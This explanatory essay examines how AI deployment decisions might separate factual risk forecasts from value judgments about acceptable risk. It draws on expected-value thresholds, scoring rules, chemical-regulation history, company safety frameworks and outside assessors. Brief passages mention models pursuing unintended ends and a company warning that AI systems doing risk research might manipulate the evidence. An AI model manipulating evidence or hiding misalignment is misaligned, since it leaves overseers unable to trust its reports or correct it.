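# Separating Value Judgments from Factual Forecasts in AI Deployment Decisions

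## The two questions inside a decision to release an AI system

A deployment decision is a choice to release an AI system, all at once or in stages, or to restrict, delay or withhold it. Whoever makes the decision has to answer two questions: what is likely to happen after a release, and how good or bad would those results be? The answer to the first is a forecast, which gives a probability or an expected quantity for something that people can later check, such as "a 0.5% chance that attackers use this model to shut down a national power grid within a year". The answer to the second is a value judgment about how good, bad or acceptable an outcome is, such as "a year of faster drug research does not make up for a thousand deaths". Economists, computer scientists and risk regulators have designed institutions that assign the two questions to different people or procedures, but nearly all the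 experience with those institutions comes from outside AI.

Suppose that the board of an AI company meets to decide whether to release a new model. A release would bring a benefit worth B. It would also raise the probability of one large harm by p, and that harm, if it came, would be a loss of size L. A board that goes by expected value multiplies the loss by its added probability and releases the model if

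B > pL.

Dividing both sides by L turns this into a limit on the probability. The board releases if p is below p*, where

p* = B/L.

The risk threshold p* is the probability of a given harm above which the board judges a release unacceptable. If the benefit is $10 billion and the harm is $1 trillion, p* is 1%.

Three directors, all of whom accept the rule and put the benefit at 10 billion dollars, can still vote differently.

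| Director | Forecast (p) | Value of the harm (L) | Expected harm (pL) | Threshold (p*) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.5% | $1 trillion | $5 billion | 1% | Release |
| Baker | 0.5% | $5 trillion | $25 billion | 0.2% | Withhold |
| Clark | 2% | $1 trillion | $20 billion | 1% | Withhold |

Adams and Baker make the same forecast but disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Clark uses the same threshold as Adams but makes a different forecast. Baker and Clark both vote against release for unrelated reasons, which the vote count doesn't show. If new tests persuaded Clark that the true figure was 0.5%, Clark would switch to release, but Baker would switch only if the forecast fell below 0.2%.

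### Which evidence bears on which dispute

Adams and Clark can commission tests, study past incidents and ask what would-be attackers lack today. How much a test can change their views depends partly on how rare the harmful answers are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives only harmless answers to a benchmark of 520 prompts designed to draw out harmful ones. If someone initially thinks the model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 or to 1 in 200, then on Kaur's formula this result cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the probability falls only to about 44%. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from these rates requires further assumptions about who would act on the answers. For rare harms, then, a factual dispute can continue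 after a good deal of testing, even though better evidence could in principle settle it.

More clean prompts would not help settle the disagreement between Adams and Baker. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the kinds of questions such people have to argue about: how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when uncertainty is high. Facts can still help here by showing what people value. Regulators in other industries have studied the risks people accept when they drive, and have consulted the public. But even if a survey shows that most people share Adams's valuation, Baker can still argue that most people are wrong.

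L, like p, depends on factual forecasts, and it depends on value judgments too. Adams may have reached 1 trillion dollars by assuming that an attack would kill 100,000 people and counting each death as a loss of 10 million dollars. If Baker reached 5 trillion by counting each death as a loss of 50 million, they disagree about values. If Baker instead used Adams's figure per death but expected 500,000 deaths, they disagree about facts. The benefit also combines forecasts and value judgments, since someone must predict how many people will use the model, and for what, before anyone can judge what that use is worth. A board that wants to keep the two questions separate has to break all three numbers down into the assumptions behind them.

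### Expected value is one rule among several

A decision rule is a board's stated method for turning forecasts and valuations into a choice, such as "release if B exceeds pL". There are many kinds of harm, and the usual way to extend the rule is to add them up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes expected damages as the probability of each potential harm times its size, summed over all potential harms. Anthropic adds that it sometimes roughly estimates this sum and at other times reasons informally.

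A board does not have to decide by expected value. Under that rule, a certain loss of 10 billion dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 trillion are equally bad, but a board that fears ruin more than ordinary loss will not treat them alike. The rule also takes no account of who gains and who suffers. If the company's customers get the benefit and other people bear a risk they never agreed to, a board following the rule would still release the system as long as the benefit was large enough.

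Other industries use criteria that address such worries. According to Koessler and colleagues, a regulator may accept a risk if the people exposed have consented to it, if the operator uses the best available technology, or if the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They observe that the choice among such criteria reflects an ethical viewpoint that people rarely make explicit. Choosing the decision rule is therefore a value judgment, and an institution that separates facts from values must assign that choice to someone. For AI, they would not yet let any risk threshold determine a decision by itself, because risk estimates are too unreliable.

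### The case for separating the questions

Disputes about release often mix the two questions. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies and reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem of controlling such models and others are unconvinced, which is a disagreement about facts. Employees also told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety, which is a complaint about what the executives value. Separating the two questions lets the parties find out what they disagree about, so that an executive doesn't answer the complaint with more test results or the technical doubt with a statement of principles.

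It also makes forecasters answerable for their forecasts. Nobody can score the remark "I think we should release", because it mixes a prediction with a preference, but anyone can score a forecast of "0.5% within a year" once the year is over. A long run of such scores shows whose forecasts deserve weight. Verbal ratings are a poor substitute for numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had raised its broad estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means roughly that the models pursue ends their developers did not intend. The new rating shows that the estimate rose, but Adams's 0.5% and Clark's 2% could both pass for "low", and the board's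 decision depends on the difference between them.

Separation also makes the people who choose the goal easier to hold to account. If the directors must publish that they value the harm at 1 trillion dollars, then shareholders, regulators and the public can object to that figure without having to master the technical evidence. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company has strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once it has seen the estimate, and that setting a threshold beforehand removes the opportunity. They also warn that a fixed threshold gives the company more reason to push the estimate down. Separation therefore needs some independent check on the forecasters.

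Risk managers already divide the work this way, at least in principle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the standard sequence, in which analysts estimate the risk and the organisation then compares the estimate with criteria it set during planning. The review also finds that methods for judging the overall risk of an advanced AI system remain underdeveloped.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, makes a similar division in the reports it requires. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, these regular reports must include an overall risk assessment and, under a separate heading, a "risk-benefit determination" that explains whether the benefits justify the risks. But the same people handle both parts. Internal experts draft the whole report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible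 Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the system. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' systems pose much of the risk anyway.

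In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced these reports, Williams and Freund see value in the added openness but object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that the company could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. This would add a second review, but it would not by itself separate the two questions, since the board would still be judging facts and values together.

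A further argument, about incentives, comes from economic theory and not from any AI release. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) studies a group whose members each have private information about a set of projects and also prefer some projects to others. If one procedure collects both the information and the preferences, a member can give false information to help a favourite project win, or misstate a preference so that the group picks the project on which that member's predictions will earn the most.

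Monroe and Waggoner's remedy has two stages, with the same people taking part in both. In the first, members forecast how each project would affect outsiders, and the mechanism pays them according to the eventual result. In the second, they buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought, and the mechanism combines the votes with the forecasts. It then chooses a project by a lottery weighted towards those with more support. Monroe and Waggoner prove that, with two projects, welfare in even the worst equilibrium is close to the best achievable when no member's stake is large compared with the total.

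The proof suggests that separate procedures for the two questions can provide much of the benefit of separate people, even when the same people must answer both. But it assumes that the members know their own preferences from the start, that their information concerns only the effects on outsiders, and that somebody can eventually measure those effects or a decent proxy for them. It also requires a condition on individual stakes that a board of five directors with large shareholdings would not meet.

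### Forecasts, scores and contracts

A deployment decision calls for a conditional forecast, which predicts an outcome supposing that a stated event takes place. An example is "if the company releases the model in March, there is a 3% chance of a serious incident by December". The supposition and the outcome both need exact terms, or nobody will be able to say later whether the forecast was right. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators act on such forecasts, and gives an example that specifies the date, the place, the number of deaths and the part played by the model. Suppose that OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access before June 1, 2028, and without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. What is the probability that, by June 1, 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere in the world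 kills at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause?

The p in the board's formula is the causal effect of the decision, which is the difference it makes to the outcome when the background facts stay the same. Suppose that, with the same model, attackers and rival products, the chance of the harm is 3.4% if the company releases the model and 3.0% if it keeps the model for internal use. The causal effect of release is then 0.4 percentage points. The chance of the harm without a release is rarely zero. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and a board that assumes it does will overstate p.

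A conditional forecast can be accurate and still be a bad guide to the causal effect of releasing a model. If forecasters know that the board releases a model only after reassuring private tests, they will forecast a low probability of harm given release, partly because a release would indicate that the tests went well. Abaluck grants that a decision-maker in principle wants to know how each possible action would change the probability, but defends conditional forecasts as a signal that some action is needed.

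One measure of a forecaster's record is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 500 possible incidents, about 10 of them should happen. Good calibration alone does not show that a forecaster can tell a dangerous release from a safe one. If 10 of 100 releases lead to an incident, a forecaster who says "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated, despite giving the dangerous releases the same forecast as the safe ones.

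The other is the Brier score, which does reflect that difference. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The forecaster who always says "10%" averages 0.09 over the hundred releases. A second forecaster who says "50%" for twenty releases that include all ten incidents, and "0%" for the other eighty, is equally well calibrated but averages 0.05.

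The Brier score is also the basis of a proper scoring rule, a payment or score that a forecaster maximises, in expectation, by reporting true beliefs. A payment of 1 dollar minus the Brier score is an example. To see why it works, let q be what the forecaster believes and r what the forecaster reports. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals q. If forecasts were scored by the plain gap instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the risk was 2% would do better to report zero, because the expected gap would be 0.02, compared with 0.0392 for an honest report.

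The incentive to report honestly can be very weak when the harm is rare. If Clark believes the risk is 2% but reports 0.5%, Clark's expected Brier score worsens only from 0.0196 to 0.0198, while the forecast drops from above the board's 1% threshold to below it. A forecaster who is paid a few dollars for accuracy and holds shares in the company has little reason not to understate the risk.

Markets produce forecasts by letting people trade on their predictions. An event contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event has a 5% chance expects the contract to pay 5 cents on average, so they would expect to profit by buying it at 3 cents. Such buying raises the price and selling by doubters lowers it, so an observer can read a price of 4 cents as a forecast of about 4%.

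In a conditional contract, the exchange cancels the trade if a stated condition fails. Suppose a trader pays 4 cents for a contract on a serious incident, conditional on a model's release. If the company releases the model, the trader collects 1 dollar if an incident follows and loses the 4 cents if none does. If the company withholds the model, the trader gets the 4 cents back. The trader can gain or lose money only if the model is released, so she breaks even on average when the price equals the probability of an incident given release. The price is therefore a conditional forecast, and like any conditional forecast, it can differ from the causal effect of release.

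### What each design hands to whom

In expert forecasting, selected people or AI models whose past scores others can inspect answer the factual question. The board or a regulator still makes the value judgments and sets the decision rule. In Abaluck's scheme, for example, forecasters supply the probabilities. Abaluck leaves the level at which a regulator should step in for separate analysis, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action.

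A prediction market, where people trade event contracts, lets anyone willing to bet money forecast the answer to the factual question. The board no longer chooses the forecasters, but it still chooses the question and can ignore the market price.

A decision market gives traders more power. It consists of one prediction market for each option, and the exchange cancels the trades on options not chosen. The board, or an electorate, first sets a measurable goal, and traders then bet on how well release, delay and refusal would each serve it. If the board has committed to the option with the best price, the traders' forecasts determine the choice without further review by the directors. Futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that votes define the goal and decision markets choose the policy, applies the same division to government. It relies most heavily on the distinction between facts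 and values, because it needs forecasts free of hidden value judgments and a goal that people can state in full before they see the forecasts. Critics doubt that either is possible.

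## Estimating risk and deciding what risk is acceptable

American regulators of toxic chemicals had to estimate risks and decide which were acceptable decades before AI companies did. Critics worried that officials at agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could adjust a scientific estimate to suit a decision they had already made, and some wanted a separate scientific organisation to produce the estimates. Congress asked for a study of the idea. In 1983 the National Academies published the resulting report by a National Research Council committee, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which became known as the Red Book. Regulators widely adopted its framework.

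### What the Red Book recommended

The committee used the term "risk assessment" for the factual work of defining the health effects of exposure to a hazard from the available evidence. Risk management means weighing possible policies and choosing among them, which combines the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns. For a solvent in drinking water, assessors would ask whether it causes cancer, how the probability of cancer rises with the dose, and how much of it people drink. They would then use the answers to describe the risk and its uncertainty.

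The National Academies committee first recommended that agencies keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between estimating risk and deciding what risk is acceptable. It had surveyed agencies with different structures and found no clear evidence that separating the staffs kept policy concerns out of the science. Separation also had drawbacks. Assessors who don't know which regulations an agency is considering can't calculate how much exposure each would leave. An official who never speaks to the assessors may not learn how weak the evidence is, or which assumptions most affect the result. The committee therefore opposed moving assessment out of the agencies and left each agency to decide how to organise its staff.

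In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on choices such as which safeguards developers build and how they test them, rather than being a fixed probability. If so, "the risk of release" is not well defined until the forecaster knows which safeguards are planned, and somebody on the decision-making side has to list the options.

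The committee proposed procedures rather than separate organisations. Before an important decision, an agency would publish a written assessment that distinguished its scientific basis from its policy basis. Independent scientists, who could not work for the agency or have a substantial economic interest in the substance, would then review it. The agency would not have to follow their advice, because the committee wanted the agency to remain responsible for the decision.

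Agencies would also adopt common guidelines for filling gaps in the evidence. Experiments that give animals high doses of a chemical do not establish what low doses do to people, so an assessor has to choose an extrapolation method. The committee accepted that such choices mix science with policy. But fixing the method in advance for all chemicals makes it harder for an official to pick the one that gives a convenient answer for a particular chemical.

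None of this would supply the missing data. The committee thought the basic problem was how little anyone knew about the hazards, and warned that people who disliked an agency's decisions would still dislike many of them after any reorganisation.

### How the later reports judged the result

In a workshop talk summarised in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), D. Warner North, a member of the 1983 committee, said that one could argue practice had "gone too far" in separating assessment from management. North also complained that agencies had used simple methods, designed for screening large numbers of chemicals, in major regulatory decisions. These were North's opinions, not a finding of the 1993 committee.

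The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) restated the original position and called physical separation inadvisable. It also reported several commentators' complaint that the conceptual distinction had become a procedural one. Their main example was an EPA office that published toxicity values for the offices that wrote regulations. The 1994 committee listed this among many criticisms and stressed that it was not endorsing them. The evidence that separation went too far is therefore the opinion of experienced people. Neither report compared the quality of decisions made with more and with less separation.

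The 1994 report also recounts how the United States arrived at a number for acceptable risk. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA must first decide what concentration of a hazardous air pollutant was safe, without considering technological feasibility, and could consider feasibility only when it then chose a margin of safety. The court said that safe did not have to mean risk-free, but it gave no figure. After taking public comment, the EPA adopted a presumption that a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person was acceptable, and it aimed to bring as many people as possible below 1 in 1 million. In 1990 Congress required technology-based controls first and gave risk estimates a secondary role. A court, an agency and Congress all helped decide what risk to accept, and the companies that emitted the pollutants had no power to set the limit.

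### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The EPA's figures are risk thresholds, like the board's p* = B/L. Koessler and colleagues collect others. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. Many industries with two such limits require an operator whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

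Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries rather than deriving them from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances sets the unacceptable yearly probability at 1 in 10,000, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels sets it at 1 in a billion. Maritime regulators did attempt a calculation. They used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per life lost, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue would miss much of the value of, say, a fundamental scientific advance.

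AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of model ability that stand in for risk and trigger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Testers can look for that ability in a laboratory before release, but they can't observe how many people would try to use it or how well the police and public health services would respond.

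Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds using a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to a harm. As an invented example, suppose that 20 groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and that a board will accept an added risk of at most 1% a year. The board can then let each group's chance of success rise by about 0.05 percentage points, since 20 × 0.05% = 1%. Biologists would estimate what a model would have to do to help a group that much, and this ability would become the capability threshold. If the number of groups later doubled and nobody revised the capability threshold, it would allow an added risk of 2% a year, twice what the board had accepted.

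The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reached a similar view of the trade-off in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The paper describes risk thresholds as the most directly linked to effects on society but hard to implement, because AI has no long record of accidents and may fail in new ways. Limits on the computing power used in training are easy to measure but are a poor measure of danger. The paper calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between the two. The forum's members at the time included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

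The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company assesses whether it is safe enough to deploy with its safeguards in place. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon requires them to "appropriately mitigate" it. Applying the words "sufficiently" and "appropriately" requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and neither company attaches a number to them in the passages the forum quotes.

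Even deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can take a lot of judgment. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at twice their previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If three times the computing power and three times the efficiency would normally give a 9-fold gain in a year, doubling means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. The company revised this threshold in July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

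Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November, a document released with the model Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that Anthropic was uncertain but did not think the model met the threshold. The next day, the company announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. But if a company can meet the threshold because of what it expects to happen, deciding whether it has met the threshold partly involves forecasting.

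### Should a risk threshold decide?

Setting a limit early guards against after-the-fact excuses, and Koessler and colleagues see several other advantages in risk thresholds. A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, so it can't mistakenly restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. It also expresses different dangers in the same unit. A company that limits expected deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons to the same level has less reason to spend heavily on one while neglecting the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could provide this benefit, but estimates are easier to ignore without a threshold.

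With risk thresholds, regulators would also not have to prescribe particular safeguards that may soon be out of date. They could set the limit and let companies find the cheapest way to stay under it. But they would need enough expertise to check each company's risk estimate, and perhaps to produce their own.

The main objection is that the estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rates a severe, pervasive and undetected form of misalignment as "very unlikely", and rates catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean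 1% and 60% gets a chance of catastrophe of at most 0.4%. With 5% and 55%, the limit is about 2.3%, so whether the risk meets a 1% threshold would depend on how the reader interprets the phrases.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology whose consequences nobody can foresee, and that its makers are not wholly responsible for those consequences. Koessler and colleagues answer that courts face this problem whenever they decide which consequences of an act a person must answer for. Regulators would likewise have to specify which harms count. Koessler and colleagues think the case for a threshold is strongest where a single event could do large-scale damage and courts could not hold any company between the developer and the harm accountable.

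People who estimate risk also face a temptation to report a low figure. One remedy is to have a different assessor judge how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the agent, so that no assessor controls the total. This works only if the assessors are not all biased in the same direction. If there are five stages and each assessor lowers the probability of one stage by 20%, the overall probability, which is the product of the five, falls by about two thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Koessler and colleagues also suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors.

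The last objection is that people will not agree on the value judgments behind a threshold. The reply is that companies already make these judgments each time they release a model, without stating them.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A company would use them mainly to help set its capability thresholds, alongside expert judgment and principles of safe design. It could also compare a risk estimate directly with the risk threshold before a release. An estimate above the threshold would not automatically block the release, but the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. Companies could rely more on risk thresholds as estimates improve.

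This is sensible given the state of the estimates, but it partly defeats the purpose of a threshold. If a company may set aside its limit whenever it has good reason to distrust the estimate, it can argue about what risk is acceptable after seeing the result, which the threshold was supposed to prevent. Much then depends on who judges the argument, since a regulator with a veto is a stronger check than a chief executive who has already announced a launch date.

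### Who estimates and who accepts the risk today

Companies do most of the work both in estimating risk and in deciding what risk is acceptable. The table shows who does each under the main frameworks and, for comparison, under the EU's code of practice.

| Framework | Who runs the tests | Who sets the threshold | Who makes the decision | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Company experts, with outside testers where appropriate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must consent if the case leans heavily on the risk from other developers |
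| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Company staff, with some outside testing | Company leadership | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Board |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Company staff, with some outside testing | Company | Internal governance body | No outside body |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Developer, usually with independent evaluators | Developer | Developer | European Commission, under the AI Act |

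The thresholds in Anthropic's framework used to work more like strict rules, but they have moved towards informing decisions rather than determining them. According to Williams and Freund, the original 2023 version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

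Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish each change. It published four revisions between April and July 2026, three of which altered a capability threshold. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company able to change its commitments at any time is ultimately asking for trust. An annual outside review offers limited reassurance because it focuses on whether Anthropic followed its procedures rather than whether the results were good.

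At OpenAI the advisers and the decision-makers are at least different people. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and management takes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. But the group is already making a value judgment when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach in a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, company staff likewise make the case that a model is safe, and an internal body decides whether the case is adequate.

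Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to writing down in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They define tiers of risk, mainly in terms of model capabilities, explain why those tiers are appropriate, and allow a margin of safety. They may go ahead only if they find each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The code does not set the acceptable level, so each developer sets its own and judges itself against it. Unlike the company frameworks, the code is backed by a public authority. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had powers under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers.

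A company that decides what risk is acceptable can delay releases as well as approve them. Anthropic had judged its earlier models safe enough to release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

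### What outside assessors change

Two arrangements made in late 2026 give outsiders a role in estimating risk. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot block them (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assesses an agreed part of OpenAI's work and publishes its own conclusions, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

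These assessors can find evidence that a company's staff missed or had reason to play down, and make it public. This partly meets the need for an independent check on the risk estimates, but the company still decides whether to accept the risk. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners report to a regulator that can order the bank to change course. METR can publish a report, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

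The outside reviews that Anthropic's policy requires are similar. Anthropic must commission one when a Risk Report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers need the Trust's approval and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks them whether the information and reasoning are adequate, where they disagree, and how to reduce the risk further. They have 30 days to comment after receiving the report, which may be after the board has seen it. The policy does not give them a vote on whether to proceed.

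The 1983 committee designed its review panels in much the same way, with independent scientists whose advice did not bind the agency. But the agency making the final decision was a public body that had to answer to Congress and the courts if it rejected its reviewers' criticism, whereas a company that does so answers mainly to its board, shareholders and customers.

Independence may also become harder to secure as AI does more of the analysis. The August Risk Report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. The company's policy warns that, once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts will have to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. An outside assessor who relied on the same models would have the same problem.

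### Who has the authority to set the limit

Critics often say that these arrangements let developers decide what risk is acceptable when society should decide. Most of the people who bear the risk have no say in the company's decision. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, though they also want companies to start experimenting with their own.

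Experts are also broadly uncomfortable leaving the choice to companies. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists in government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43. A plan for companies to set them now and governments later scored −1.03. Respondents also disagreed, though less strongly, that governments alone should set them (−0.42). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

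The survey is better evidence about companies than about governments. The mean of −1.43 for companies makes a large group in favour unlikely, but the mean of −0.42 for governments is compatible with a real division of opinion. The sample was not random, and about a third of those who gave their location lived in the United States. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool. Participants outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds (0.70), while those in the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08).

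The Frontier Model Forum writes that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires public discussion and governance structures that represent collective values. Anthropic goes further and says that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Developers defend making these decisions themselves for now on the grounds that no such body yet exists for the whole industry and somebody has to decide in the meantime. Anthropic adds that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

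The defence explains why companies decide now, but it doesn't show that they decide well or should keep their reasons vague. A company can publish a number for the risk it accepts without waiting for a law. The argument about competitors is strongest when a rival already offers a similar model and weakest when a company is well ahead, which is when Anthropic still promises to wait.

Under one 2026 proposal, an authority, rather than the developer, would publicly set a tolerated failure rate before a system is certified. The authority would make the value judgment, and testers would then determine whether the system meets that rate. The chosen rate determines how much testing is necessary. If a system fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the rate is under 1 in 1,000, testers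 therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and for 1 in 10,000 they need about 30,000. This method suits failures that testers can provoke and count, such as wrong diagnoses by a medical system. It would be much less useful for a catastrophe that depends on what attackers do after release.

A limit for each system would still leave the question of how to add risks together. The same question arose earlier in chemical regulation, where the National Research Council listed the combined risk from several chemicals among the matters that critics thought the EPA had overlooked. US regulators of rocket launches adopted a simple solution. They once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the old total of 90. The company frameworks have separate capability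 thresholds for biological, cyber and other dangers but no comparable formula for the total. The EU code requires a judgment about overall risk but gives no method for calculating it.

Adding up risk across companies is harder still. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. If ten developers each release a model that adds an independent 0.2% chance of the same catastrophe, the combined chance is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%, even though each developer could truthfully report staying below a 1% limit. To keep the total under 1%, somebody would need the authority to divide that allowance among the ten.

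## Expert forecasts of what a release would cause

Holding a release to a limit of 1%, or dividing that limit among ten developers, requires an estimate of the risk. Analysts have to base much of that estimate on expert judgment because there have been so few past incidents. Nuclear regulators also rely on expert judgment, and researchers have developed formal methods for collecting it. The best known is the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), its core features are repeated rounds of estimates, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between the experts.

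### How a panel produces a forecast

A panel begins with a question that somebody can later settle, such as "Will the FBI's annual report put ransomware losses for 2027 above $1 billion?" This question specifies a year, an amount and a source, without which a question like "Will AI help criminals?" has no clear answer.

A pilot study on AI and cybercrime shows how hard such forecasts are to make. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) set out to convert AI models' scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, into probabilities of harm. It used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took on each. Experts were asked how likely a cybercrime group would be to succeed in creating malware with a model's help if a particular exercise were the hardest the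 model could solve. They were told that the probability without AI was 25%.

The experts still wanted to know how well the target defended itself, how long the group had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. Two of them misread the question, so Murray and colleagues excluded their answers. Nobody could score the other answers, because nobody can observe how often criminals fail with a hypothetical model.

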